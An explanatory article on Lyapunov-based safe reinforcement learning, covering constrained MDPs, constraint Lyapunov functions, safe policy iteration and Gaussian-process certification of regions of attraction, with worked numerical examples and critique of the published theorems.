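# Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning and its approximate Lyapunov functions

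## What is a Lyapunov function, and why use one in reinforcement learning?

Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning is a group of methods for training a decision-making program, called an agent, under a safety requirement. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to low cost or high reward. A Lyapunov function is a non-negative function of a system's state whose behaviour over one step implies a property of the system's whole future. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in the late 19th century to study the stability of differential equations. Control engineers have relied on it for decades, and since about 2000 researchers have tried to apply it to learning agents.

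### States, policies and budgets

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state x, for instance the position and speed of a robot. The agent takes an action a and pays a cost, and the system moves to a next state x′, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy gives, for every state, the total cost the agent can expect from there onwards. (Much of the literature counts rewards and maximises them, which only flips the sign.)

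A value function adds up costs over a long and possibly endless future. Yet an equation about a single step pins it down, as the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains: the value of a state equals the cost of the present step plus the expected value of the next state. The Bellman operator is the right-hand side of that equation, read as an operation on functions. It takes any function V of the state and returns a new one:

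T[V](x) = expected cost at x + expected V(x′), with actions chosen by π.

The policy's value function is the only function this operation leaves unchanged, provided that runs end in bounded time or later costs are discounted.

To account for safety, *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In addition to the task cost, a CMDP has a safety cost d(x), which measures harm, and a budget d₀. The agent must minimise its task cost among policies whose expected total safety cost from the start state x₀ is at most d₀. A policy's cost value function D gives its expected future safety cost from each state.

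Suppose a delivery robot can reach its dock directly or by a shortcut over a wet tile that carries a safety cost of 1. A policy that takes the shortcut one time in five has D = 1 at the tile and D = 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 at the start. This exceeds a budget of 0.1, which allows the shortcut at most one time in ten.

### One step in place of a whole trajectory

The Lyapunov argument is easiest to see in a system whose state is a single number, x. Suppose the target is x = 0 and each step halves x. From 8, the system goes to 4, then 2, then 1. The function v(x) = |x| is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. After one step its value is 0.5|x|, which is smaller than |x| unless x is already zero. Because this holds for every x, it proves that the system approaches zero from every starting point, without the need to follow infinitely many trajectories that never end.

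*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves the general version. Let the system move from x to f(x), and let v be continuous, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If v(f(x)) < v(x) at every state other than the target, every trajectory that starts close enough to the target converges to it. This inequality is called the decrease condition, and a function that meets all these requirements is called a stability Lyapunov function.

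The proof uses a bounded level set of v, which contains all states where v is at most some value c. For v = |x|, this is the interval from −c to c. A trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave, because v never rises. The values of v along the trajectory keep falling but cannot go below zero, so they approach a limit. If that limit were positive, the trajectory would stay in a closed band of states away from the target. Because v and f are continuous, v would drop by at least some fixed γ > 0 at each step in this band. It would then eventually fall below the limit, which is a contradiction, so the limit must be zero. Without continuity, the drops could shrink towards zero while the state was still far from the target.

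A region of attraction is a set of states such that a system starting in the set stays there and converges to the target. For the halving system, every interval around zero qualifies, but this isn't true of most systems. If x instead becomes 0.5x + 0.5x³ at each step, the new |x| is 0.5|x|(1 + x²), which is smaller than the old one only while |x| is below 1. From 0.9, the state moves to about 0.81, then 0.68, and converges to zero. From 1.2, it moves to about 1.46, then 2.30, and never returns. We can tell from the decrease condition, without simulating the system, that the level set with c = 0.9 is a region of attraction and the one with c = 1.2 is not.

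For an agent, the dynamics f include the policy π, because the next state depends on the action and the action depends on π. Changing the policy therefore changes f, and the Lyapunov conditions must be checked again.

### Lipschitz constants, Gaussian processes and critics

A condition that must hold at every state of a continuous system covers infinitely many points, and often nobody has written down the system's dynamics. Many of the methods in this field are designed to handle these two difficulties.

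A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If f has Lipschitz constant L on some set, then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y in that set, so a check at one point also covers nearby points. On the interval from −1 to 1, the cubic system above has Lipschitz constant 2. At x = 0.5 the next state is 0.3125, so from any start within 0.01 of 0.5 the next state is at most 0.3325. The start itself is at least 0.49, so a single evaluation proves the decrease for the whole small interval. The constant depends on the region as well as the function, and between −2 and 2 the constant for the same system is 6.5. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) assume a Lipschitz bound from the start, reasoning that in a discontinuous system a slight change of policy can change the behaviour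 drastically.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. It uses noisy measurements to produce a best guess μ and an uncertainty σ at each input, where σ is small near the measurements and grows away from them. Berkenkamp and colleagues model the unknown dynamics this way. Their safety proof requires the model to be well calibrated, which means that, with a chosen high probability, the true next state lies within a fixed multiple of σ from μ at all states and actions at once. If the model predicts a move from 0.9 to 0.45, with a margin of 0.1 either way, even the worst case of 0.55 is still below 0.9.

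A critic is a neural network that learns to estimate the value of states or actions, while a second component, the actor, holds the policy. After each step, the training procedure compares the critic's estimate for the old state with that step's cost plus the critic's estimate for the new state, and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. Because training minimises an average of these gaps over the steps the agent has taken, a well-trained critic can have small errors across the states the agent visits often and a large error at one particular state. In states the agent has never visited, the critic's output is extrapolation.

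### Why penalties were not enough

The common way to train an agent under a safety budget is to add the safety cost to the objective, so that the agent minimises its task cost plus λ times the amount by which its safety cost exceeds the budget. If λ is fixed, the designer has to guess the right value. Lagrangian (or primal-dual) methods instead adjust λ during training. It rises while the agent is over budget and can fall once it is under budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the adjusted λ "a learned price of constraint violation".

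The weakness is that the Lagrange multiplier reacts to violations only after they happen. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the usual update to integral control, which responds to accumulated past error. This update oscillates and overshoots, causing constraint violations during training. Their method damps the oscillations by adding terms for the current error and its trend. The problem persists, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller to address it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a delay that makes training alternate between violations and excessive caution, and finds the problem worse when a network supplies a separate multiplier for each state.

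Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that earlier bounds for these methods allowed caution in one episode to offset a violation in another. If the budget is 10 and the agent's policies alternate between costs of 15 and 5, the violations sum to zero, though every second episode is unsafe. Müller and colleagues proved the first bound without this cancellation for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. The bound applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and it guarantees small violations in most episodes, but not in all of them.

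A related problem is that guarantees for primal-dual methods typically apply to a mixture, a policy picked at random from all those that training produced, and any single policy in the mixture may badly violate the constraint. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm with a guarantee for the final policy, to within a chosen error. This somewhat weakens the 2018 complaint by Chow and colleagues that a Lagrangian policy is safe only asymptotically, though the complaint still largely holds for the policies an agent uses before the final one.

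The designer can impose a one-step condition on each new policy before the agent uses it. If the condition holds at every state, the policy is safe in the sense that the Lyapunov function encodes, even if it performs the task poorly. This is the guarantee that matters for a robot that learns on real hardware, because the damage would happen during training.

### An agent that could not choose badly

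*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) gives the clearest version of the argument for using Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, trace the practice back to this article, but it is a little older. Perkins and Barto credit Singh and colleagues with quite similar work on robot motion in 1994, and Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto wrote a technical report, *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, in 2000.

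Its main example is a pendulum that hangs down and has to swing up to a balanced position. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent must rock it back and forth to build up energy. Once a second, the agent chose between two controllers that Perkins and Barto had written by hand, rather than setting the motor's torque itself. Both controllers push in the direction of the swing, one about twice as hard as the other. The Lyapunov function L was the energy the pendulum still needed. Under either controller, L falls by at least some fixed amount Δ each second, whatever the state. Since L is positive until the pendulum has enough energy, the pendulum must have enough after at most L/Δ choices, rounded up. This proof holds whichever controller the agent picks each time, so it applies even if the agent is exploring, following a bad policy or choosing at random.

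In simulation, this agent brought the pendulum up in every trial, and its slowest test took 35.2 seconds. A less restricted agent, which chose between constant torques and a simple balancing controller, succeeded within the 900-second limit in only about half of its first ten test trials. Another agent could choose constant torques as well as the two energy-raising controllers, and some of its tests also ran out of time. The agents succeeded reliably only when every available action lowered L.

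By the end of training, the safe agent took 21.0 seconds on average to swing the pendulum up, while the less restricted one took 18.7. The fastest way up sometimes involves braking against the swing to turn the pendulum round sooner. This briefly loses energy, so the decrease condition rules it out. A simulated robot arm with three joints showed the same tradeoff between safety and performance on a larger scale. Late in training, the constrained agent's average test cost was 320, compared with 284 for the unconstrained one, but its highest cost in a single test was 2,412, compared with 244,510.

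The guarantee depended on Perkins and Barto knowing the dynamics exactly and designing a Lyapunov function by hand. They noted that an agent with known dynamics can learn in simulation, where a crash harms nobody. In that case, a safety guarantee during learning is less necessary.

Later methods try to learn what Perkins and Barto assumed. Chow and colleagues use the cost value function of a policy already within budget to build a constraint Lyapunov function, which bounds expected future safety cost. Berkenkamp and colleagues test the decrease condition on dynamics estimated from data. Methods for larger problems rely more on neural networks and random samples. This creates a recurring difficulty in the field, because the Lyapunov argument needs its inequality to hold at every state, while trained functions are known to be right only on average.

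The halving system shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose a learned model predicts that x becomes 0.5x, and the real system does the same except between 0.099 and 0.101, where the state doesn't change. The model is then correct at 99.9% of states between −1 and 1. But a system that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1, where it stays. In total, 1.5% of starting states in the interval end up stuck between 0.099 and 0.101, fifteen times the share of states where the model is wrong. A test of the decrease condition at a thousand random states would miss the fault more than a third of the time.

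## How does a Lyapunov constraint keep a policy within a cost budget?

Chow and colleagues prove their main results for an agent with finitely many states and actions and exactly known transition probabilities. In that setting, a computer can check an inequality exactly at every state. This exact check is no longer possible in the learned versions of the method, SDQN and SDPI, or in the versions for continuous control.

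The theory also needs a baseline policy that is already within budget. This is a mild requirement when the dynamics are known, because the designer can ignore the task and use any standard method to find the policy with the lowest expected safety cost, which is within budget if any policy is.

### One inequality per state

With the safety cost d in place of the task cost, the Bellman operator is

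T[L](x) = d(x) + expected L(x′).

A constraint Lyapunov function is a function L that is never negative, is zero once the run has ended, and meets two further conditions:

- T[L](x) ≤ L(x) at every state x, under the baseline policy;
- L(x₀) ≤ d₀.

We can think of L(x) as a safety allowance for the rest of the run. The first condition requires the allowance at x to cover the safety cost of the current step plus the expected allowance at the next state. The baseline's cost value function D satisfies this condition with equality, so at least one such L always exists.

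Once the designer has fixed L, the agent may use any policy π for which T[L](x) ≤ L(x) at every state, now with π choosing the actions. Chow and colleagues call these the L-induced policies. All of them are within budget, and the proof takes only a few lines. At the start state, the inequality gives

L(x₀) ≥ d(x₀) + E[L(x₁)].

Wherever the agent lands, the inequality holds there too, so L(x₁) ≥ d(x₁) + E[L(x₂)]. Substituting this into the first line gives L(x₀) ≥ E[d(x₀) + d(x₁)] + E[L(x₂)], and after n steps

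L(x₀) ≥ E[d(x₀) + d(x₁) + … + d(xₙ₋₁)] + E[L(xₙ)].

Since L is never negative, we can drop the last term. The expected safety cost of the first n steps is therefore at most L(x₀) for every n, so the expected total is also at most L(x₀). Because L(x₀) ≤ d₀, the policy is within budget. By the same argument, the policy's expected future safety cost from any other state x is at most L(x).

Chow and colleagues prove this slightly differently. They apply T repeatedly until the result converges to the policy's cost value function, and they assume that every run ends within some fixed number of steps under any policy. A NeurIPS reviewer called this "very restrictive" because it means that the agent can never return to a state it has left. The assumption seems to fail in the article's own experiments, where an agent on a grid can walk in circles. In the published version, Chow and colleagues defend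 it as standard for problems of this type and add that a discount on future costs can replace it. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) restates the whole construction with such a discount, which makes harm late in a run count for less. The optimality theorems use the limit on run length, but the safety bound doesn't, because the substitution argument needs only that d and L are non-negative.

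### Where the slack comes from

The delivery robot now has a budget of 0.4. From the start state s, action a goes straight to the dock and ends the run. Action b has a lower objective cost but crosses the wet tile h first. The baseline always takes a, while the best policy within budget takes b with probability 0.4.

If the designer uses the baseline's cost value function as L, then L(s) = 0 and L(h) = 1. If p is the probability of b, the inequality at s is p × 1 ≤ 0, so p must be 0. The agent can only copy the baseline, even though the baseline leaves the entire budget unused.

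To make room for improvement, Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost ε(x) to the safety cost at each state. They define L(x) as the expected total of d + ε from x onwards under the baseline policy. The inequality for a new policy π then simplifies to

expected L(x′) under π − expected L(x′) under the baseline ≤ ε(x).

So ε(x) limits how much expected cost the agent may add at x by departing from the baseline. Let u = d₀ − D(x₀) be the budget that the baseline leaves unused. Then L(x₀) ≤ d₀ as long as the expected total of ε over a baseline run is at most u.

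Chow and colleagues first show that there is an ideal way to spread u over the states. If π* is an optimal policy within budget, there is an ε that makes L equal to the cost value function of π*. At each state, this ε is the expected future safety cost after one step of π*, minus the same quantity after one step of the baseline, with π* followed from then on in both cases. The formula in the article's appendix mistakenly swaps the two policies, but this doesn't affect the later bounds, which use only the size of ε. In the robot example, the ideal ε is 0.4 at s and 0 at h. That gives L(s) = 0.4 and L(h) = 1, so the inequality becomes p ≤ 0.4 and a single update reaches the best policy. But the designer has to know π* already to calculate this ε.

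### The optimality theorems and their assumption

The next idea is to replace the ideal ε by an upper bound. Let H be the maximum length of a run, m the largest safety cost of a single step, and δ(x) the total variation distance between π* and the baseline at x, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. No policy can collect more than Hm in safety cost, so the ideal ε at x lies between −ε*(x) and ε*(x), where

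ε*(x) = 2Hm δ(x).

Using ε* as the auxiliary cost produces a larger L, which could put L(x₀) over the budget. Assumption 1 of the article rules this out by requiring the baseline to be close to π*. The largest value of ε* must be at most the smaller of u/H and m(Hm − W)/(Hm + W), where W is the highest expected safety cost that any policy can incur from any state. The first limit keeps L(x₀) within d₀, because a run of at most H steps adds at most H × u/H = u in auxiliary cost. The second ensures that π* satisfies the inequality at every state.

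It follows that, under Assumption 1, the L built from ε* is a constraint Lyapunov function and π* is an L-induced policy (Theorem 1). Dynamic programming will then find an optimal policy (Theorem 2). Repeatedly applying a Bellman operator that minimises the task cost over only the L-induced policies converges to a unique function V*. The policy that attains this minimum is L-induced and therefore within budget, so its task cost V*(x₀) is at least the optimum. Since the minimisation also included π*, V*(x₀) can't exceed the optimum, so the two are equal.

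Nobody can check Assumption 1 without a good estimate of the distance to π*, the unknown policy the procedure is meant to find. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this, and another NeurIPS reviewer described the condition as "not verifiable computationally".

More seriously, a short calculation suggests that the assumption almost never holds when the budget matters. Moving from the baseline to π* raises the expected safety cost by the expected total of the ideal ε over a baseline run. At each state, the differences between the two policies' action probabilities sum to zero, so the ideal ε is at most half of ε*. The total rise is then at most half of H times the largest ε*, and Assumption 1 limits this bound to u/2. So if the baseline leaves any budget unused, the assumption requires π* to leave at least half of that amount unused.

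If an optimal policy π* has budget to spare, the budget isn't restricting it. If some unsafe policy had a lower task cost, the agent could follow it in a small fraction of runs, stay within budget on average, and achieve a lower task cost than π*. Assumption 1 can therefore hold only if the baseline is already optimal or the lowest task cost of any policy, safe or unsafe, is achievable within budget. The robot example meets neither condition. With H = 2, m = 1 and W = 1, Assumption 1 requires the largest ε* to be at most 0.2, but it is 1.6.

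Under Bellman's principle, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) connected this principle with optimality in a CMDP before Chow and colleagues' Theorem 2, which they present as the first result to do so. The 2011 paper discusses Haviv's 1996 example of a CMDP whose optimal policy from the start is no longer optimal from a later state, and it recovers a form of the principle by accounting for the slack the agent has used on the way. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) similarly makes the remaining budget part of the state, which allows ordinary dynamic programming but enlarges the state space. In the Lyapunov method, the allowance L(x) depends on the state alone, which takes less computation but ignores how much harm the agent has already done in the current run.

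### Choosing the slack without knowing the optimum

For practical use, Chow and colleagues replace ε* with the largest auxiliary cost that fits the budget. Let N(x) be the expected number of visits to x in a baseline run. The linear program is

maximise the sum of ε(x) over all states, subject to ε(x) ≥ 0 and the sum of N(x)ε(x) ≤ u.

Each unit of slack ε(x) uses N(x) units of the fixed budget u, where N(x) is the expected number of times the baseline visits state x. The total slack is therefore largest when all of it goes to the state that the baseline visits least. In that state ε equals u/N(x), and in every other state it is zero.

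If the designer instead requires ε to be the same everywhere, the largest possible value is

ε = u / expected number of steps in a baseline run.

When finding the expected length of a run requires a lot of computation, the designer can divide by the maximum length H instead, which is safe but gives less slack.

Slack ε at a state relaxes the inequality there, but it also raises L at that state, which tightens the inequality at every state that leads to it. A larger ε therefore doesn't always allow more policies, although the linear program assumes that it does and so gives a better chance of including the optimal one. Suppose the robot's baseline takes the shortcut one time in ten. It visits s once per run and h 0.1 times, and it leaves 0.3 of the budget unused. The linear program puts all the slack on h, where ε = 0.3/0.1 = 3. Then L(h) = 4 and L(s) = 0.4, so the inequality at s is 4p ≤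 0.4, and p stays at 0.1. The next round gives the same answer, so the robot never improves. With the baseline that never visits h, slack at h uses none of the budget, so the program can increase it without limit and has no finite solution.

A constant slack of 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27, does much better here, raising the allowed p from 0.1 to 0.314 in one update. The learned versions of the method also use a constant slack.

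### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Safe policy iteration repeats three steps. First, the agent computes L from the current policy and its unused budget. Second, it computes the current policy's expected task cost from every state. Third, at each state it picks the action probabilities with the lowest expected task cost among those that satisfy the inequality. Because the inequality is linear in the action probabilities, this third step is a small linear program at each state, with one variable per action. The new policy is the baseline for the next round.

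The table shows the robot over three rounds with constant slack. In every round L(s) = 0.4, so the new probability of b is 0.4/L(h).

| Round | Current p | Unused budget | Expected steps | ε | L(h) | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 1 | 0.400 | 1.400 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.114 | 1.286 | 0.089 | 1.089 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.033 | 1.367 | 0.024 | 1.024 | 0.391 |

Each round moves p five sevenths of the remaining distance to 0.4, and never past it. The robot could stop after any round and still have a safe policy.

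Chow and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the current policy is within budget, then u is nonnegative and a valid L exists. The current policy satisfies the new inequality, so the agent always has at least one policy to choose from. Any policy that satisfies the inequality is L-induced and therefore within budget. By induction, if the first policy is safe, every later policy in the sequence is too.

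They also prove that the task cost never rises from one round to the next, at any state. The new policy is chosen from a set that includes the current one, so its immediate task cost plus the expected old value of the next state is at most the old value of the present state. This is the Lyapunov inequality with task cost in place of safety cost, and the same chain of substitutions completes the proof. The sequence of policies converges if the designer adds small extra terms to both optimisation problems, mainly to break ties.

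In each round, safe value iteration makes one Bellman update of the estimated task cost, still restricted to L-induced policies, instead of evaluating the policy's task cost in full. It then recomputes L. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges and that its policies stay within budget, but not that each policy is at least as good as the last.

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy. Suppose the robot in the earlier example now makes two deliveries in each run, with a separate wet shortcut on each. The first shortcut saves 1 unit of task cost and the second saves 10. With a budget of 0.4, the best policy never takes the first shortcut and takes the second with probability 0.4, for an expected saving of 4. Safe policy iteration with constant slack starts from the cautious baseline and gives both deliveries the same slack. Both probabilities rise to 1/6 in the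 first round and end up at 0.2, for an expected saving of 2.2. By then the budget is used up and ε is zero, so the expected safety cost can't rise at any state. To do better, the robot would have to take more risk on the second delivery and less on the first, which would violate the inequality at the second delivery.

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, object that the Lyapunov method's guarantees require knowing how close the baseline is to the optimal policy. This is a fair criticism of the optimality theorems, but the method doesn't need that knowledge to stay within budget. In their alternative, the agent's estimated safety cost so far plus its expected future cost must be within budget at every state. Their safety proof requires successive policies to be close, with a total variation distance of at most u/(2mH²)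 at each state. For the robot, this limits the first update to 0.05, compared with the 0.286 allowed by the Lyapunov inequality. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is stricter than the original budget and that their final policy may also be suboptimal.

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) comes closer to having both properties. The agent maximises its reward plus a small multiple of the logarithm of its safety margin. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, so the policies approach the boundary from the inside. The policies the method settles on are approximately optimal. The difficulty is now in choosing the step size, since a step that is too large can cross the boundary.

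### The grid experiment

Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms on a 25 by 25 grid with known dynamics. The agent starts in one corner and must reach a randomly placed goal on the opposite side. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 1,000. With probability 0.05, the agent moves to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. The agent can pass through obstacles, but each visit to one adds 1 to the safety cost. The safety budget is 5, and a run lasts at most 200 steps. The share of squares with obstacles ranged from 0 to 0.5, and the results are averages over 20 trials. Every method started from the policy that minimises the safety cost.

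Two competing approaches replace the budget with a stricter condition that is easier to handle. The step-wise surrogate divides the budget evenly over the maximum run length, so the expected safety cost of the next step cannot exceed 5/200, or 0.025. A direct route to the goal takes at most 48 moves, and at that rate the agent would use only about 1.2 of its budget of 5. The super-martingale surrogate, which Gábor and Kalmár proposed in 1998, uses a pessimistic upper bound on the future safety cost and fixes the set of permitted policies before the task is taken into account. Chow and colleagues ran each surrogate with both policy iteration and value iteration. All four combinations stayed within budget, but their returns were hardly better than those of the cautious starting policy.

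Safe policy iteration stayed within budget and performed well at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also stayed within budget at every density, and its returns were near-optimal when obstacles were sparse but fell as density grew. Chow and colleagues attribute this drop to numerical instability. The Lagrangian method had near-optimal returns in most settings but began to exceed the budget at higher densities.

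The proof guarantees safety when the dynamics are known, so the performance of safe policy iteration is the more informative result. It found good policies on these grids, even though no theorem guaranteed that it would. The starting policy was chosen only for safety, and there was no reason to expect it to be close to optimal. But a single kind of grid is weak evidence, especially since every obstacle had the same safety cost and the only task was to reach the goal quickly.

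The last method in the comparison, the dual linear program, solves a known finite CMDP exactly. Its variables are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes each action in each state. The budget is a single linear constraint on these numbers, and the optimal policy follows from their ratios. Chow and colleagues therefore had to justify their method by its speed and its potential for problems with unknown dynamics, to which they saw no clear way of extending the linear program. On a larger, 60-by-60 grid, each round of their algorithms took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed 60 rounds, or about 25 minutes, and safe value iteration needed around 200, or about 83 minutes. The dual linear program took more than two and a half hours.

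## How does the Gaussian-process method certify a safe region?

The grid algorithms of Chow and colleagues use exact transition probabilities for a finite number of states, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues consider an agent that controls a physical system with continuous states and starts with only a rough model of how that system moves. The agent must collect data on the system itself to improve the model. The safety requirement also differs in that the agent must never enter a state from which its current policy can't bring the system back to the target. The method therefore computes a region of attraction for each policy and lets the agent experiment only inside that region.

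### What the designer has to supply

The system is deterministic and moves in discrete steps. From state x, with action a, the next state is

f(x, a) = h(x, a) + g(x, a).

Here h is the designer's existing model, for instance from the equations of mechanics, and g is its unknown error. A Gaussian process learns g from the transitions the agent has observed. Together with h, it gives a best guess μ(x, a) for the next state and a margin βσ(x, a) around it. A larger β makes the margin wider and therefore more conservative.

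The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The dynamics f have a Lipschitz constant L_f, and every policy under consideration has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_π.
- The model is well calibrated after every round of learning, with probability at least 1 − δ for all rounds together.
- The designer has a function v with Lipschitz constant L_v that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere.
- The designer has a first policy π₀ that brings the system to the target from every state in some small set S₀.

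At this stage v is only a candidate Lyapunov function, because nobody has shown that it decreases at every step. The method tests whether it does, and the test may succeed on a small region but fail on a larger one.

The assumption about π₀ means that the agent can't learn from scratch. Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which restates the method, suggests designing π₀ with the prior model h, since most models are accurate near the target and get worse further away. The thesis also allows random disturbances in the data the agent learns from, but it proves stability only for the system without them, because continual disturbances would keep the state from settling at the target.

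### A test at finitely many states

For a fixed policy π, the designer must show that the decrease condition holds at every state in a level set, even though f is uncertain at all of them.

The uncertainty is easy to deal with. If the next state is within βσ of μ, then v at the next state is at most v(μ) + L_v βσ, because v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance. Call this upper confidence bound U(x). To deal with the infinity of states, the designer lays a grid over the state space, fine enough that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. The test at a grid point x is then

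U(x) < v(x) − L_Δv τ, where L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

Without the last term, the condition would ensure only that v falls at the grid point itself, even in the worst case. The margin L_Δv τ extends this guarantee to the states between grid points. To see why, let x be any state and z its nearest grid point, which is at most τ away.

1. The policy's actions at x and z differ by at most L_π τ, so state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ.
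2. The next states therefore differ by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and the values of v there by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ.
3. The values of v at x and z themselves differ by at most L_v τ.

If z passes the test, v after one time step from z is below v(z) − L_Δv τ. By step 2, v after one time step from x is below v(z) − L_Δv τ + L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ, which equals v(z) − L_v τ. By step 3, this is at most v(x). So v also decreases after one time step from x, although the method never evaluated the model there.

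By Theorem 2 of the 2017 article, if every grid point in the level set {v ≤ c} passes, the whole level set is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. A finer grid doesn't lower this probability, because the only chance event is whether the model's margins are right everywhere. If they are, the rest of the argument is deterministic.

The theorem doesn't require testing grid points outside the level set, but a state just inside the edge can have its nearest grid point just outside. Certifying a slightly smaller level set, with c − L_v τ in place of c, closes this gap because every state in that set has its nearest grid point among those tested.

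*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea for the test, using a fixed policy. The paper works in continuous time, where the condition is that the rate of change of v is negative. Its test requires the upper bound on that rate to be below −Lτ at each grid point, where L is the rate's own Lipschitz constant. The agent therefore has to measure how fast the state is changing, which Berkenkamp later called restrictive. The 2017 version needs only the states before and after each step.

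With the policy and v fixed, finding the largest certified region means searching over a single number, c. The designer can also enforce limits on the state, such as a maximum angle for a robot's joint, by keeping c below the smallest value that v takes outside those limits. The level set then lies within the limits, and the system never leaves the level set.

### A worked example

The halving system can be written as f(x, a) = x + a with the policy a = −0.5x. Take v(x) = |x| again. The corner at zero does no harm, since the version in the thesis needs v to be Lipschitz but not smooth. The constants are L_f = 1, L_π = 0.5 and L_v = 1, which gives

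L_Δv = 1 × 1 × (0.5 + 1) + 1 = 2.5.

Suppose the grid points are 0.02 apart, so τ = 0.01 and the margin is 0.025. Suppose also that the model's mean prediction is exactly right but its uncertainty βσ is 0.05 everywhere. The test is then 0.5|x| + 0.05 < |x| − 0.025, which holds only where |x| > 0.15.

| Grid point x | Best guess for next v | Worst case U(x) | Must be below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
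| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.375 | pass |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.175 | pass |
| 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.135 | pass |
| 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.115 | fail |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | fail |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.025 | fail |

The real system converges from all of these states, including those that fail the test. Those states fail because the two safety margins add up to more than the distance the system moves in one step, and that distance shrinks as x approaches zero. At x = 1, the point would still pass with a model error of almost 0.475, but at x = 0.16 the error must be below 0.055.

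Part of the margin comes from the way L_Δv adds up worst cases. In this system the action partly cancels any change in the state, so the true change in v over one step, −0.5|x|, has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. The formula doesn't account for this cancellation and gives a constant five times as large. With a constant of 0.5, all points above 0.11 would pass. Estimating these constants is a serious problem, and so is the amount of computation a fine grid requires in systems with many state variables.

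### The hole around the target

More data and a finer grid shrink the set of states that fail the test, but they can't remove it. In the example, the test fails wherever |x| is at most 2 × (uncertainty + 2.5τ), and this bound is positive for any grid. In general, the test always fails at the grid point nearest to the target. There v is at most L_v τ, which is less than the margin L_Δv τ, so the test would require v to be negative after one step, which is impossible.

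Taken literally, Theorem 2 could therefore certify only tiny level sets, because any larger one contains this grid point. The method needs a separate reason to believe that the system behaves well near the target, and S₀ provides it. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the initial confidence bounds so that states in S₀, under the actions of π₀, count as having passed the test. Such a bound is false at the target, where it would put v below zero, so this step is best read as an instruction to skip the test there. The 2016 article makes the exemption more explicit by defining the certified region as the union of S₀ and the tested level set.

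Outside S₀, the test shows that v keeps falling until the system enters S₀. Inside S₀, π₀ is assumed to bring the system to the target. The exemption from the test covers only π₀'s actions, so a later policy must either repeat those actions near the target or be proved stable there in some other way.

In the example, S₀ has to include every state with |x| up to 0.15. If it reached only to 0.1, the grid points at 0.12 and 0.14 would be outside S₀ and would also fail the check that the Lyapunov function decreases. Every larger level set contains those points, so the agent couldn't use any larger set until it had taken measurements inside S₀. A Gaussian process assumes that nearby states behave similarly, so measurements near 0.1 also reduce the uncertainty at 0.12. Once the uncertainty just outside S₀ falls to 0.025, the hole fits inside S₀ and the certified region can grow. If S₀ reached only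 to 0.04, no amount of data would be enough on this grid, because even a perfect model leaves a hole of 0.05.

The designer has to ensure that the assumption holds. Berkenkamp and colleagues say it is enough for the prior model h to be stable at the target and for its error g to be flat there, so that h dominates nearby. Their pendulum experiment doesn't meet this condition, because its prior model has the wrong mass and a heavier pendulum responds less to the same torque, even at the balance point. The first controller did stabilise the pendulum locally, but this didn't follow from the condition, and the agent couldn't have learned it from data before it started.

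### Improving the policy

Whether a state passes depends on the action the policy takes there. In the example, the stronger policy a = −0.8x cuts |x| to a fifth of its value at each step. Its larger Lipschitz constant raises the margin to 0.028, but with the same uncertainty, the threshold for passing still falls from |x| = 0.15 to about 0.1. If the agent has rarely tried such strong actions, the model's predictions for them will be more uncertain. With an uncertainty of 0.2, only states with |x| above 0.285 would pass.

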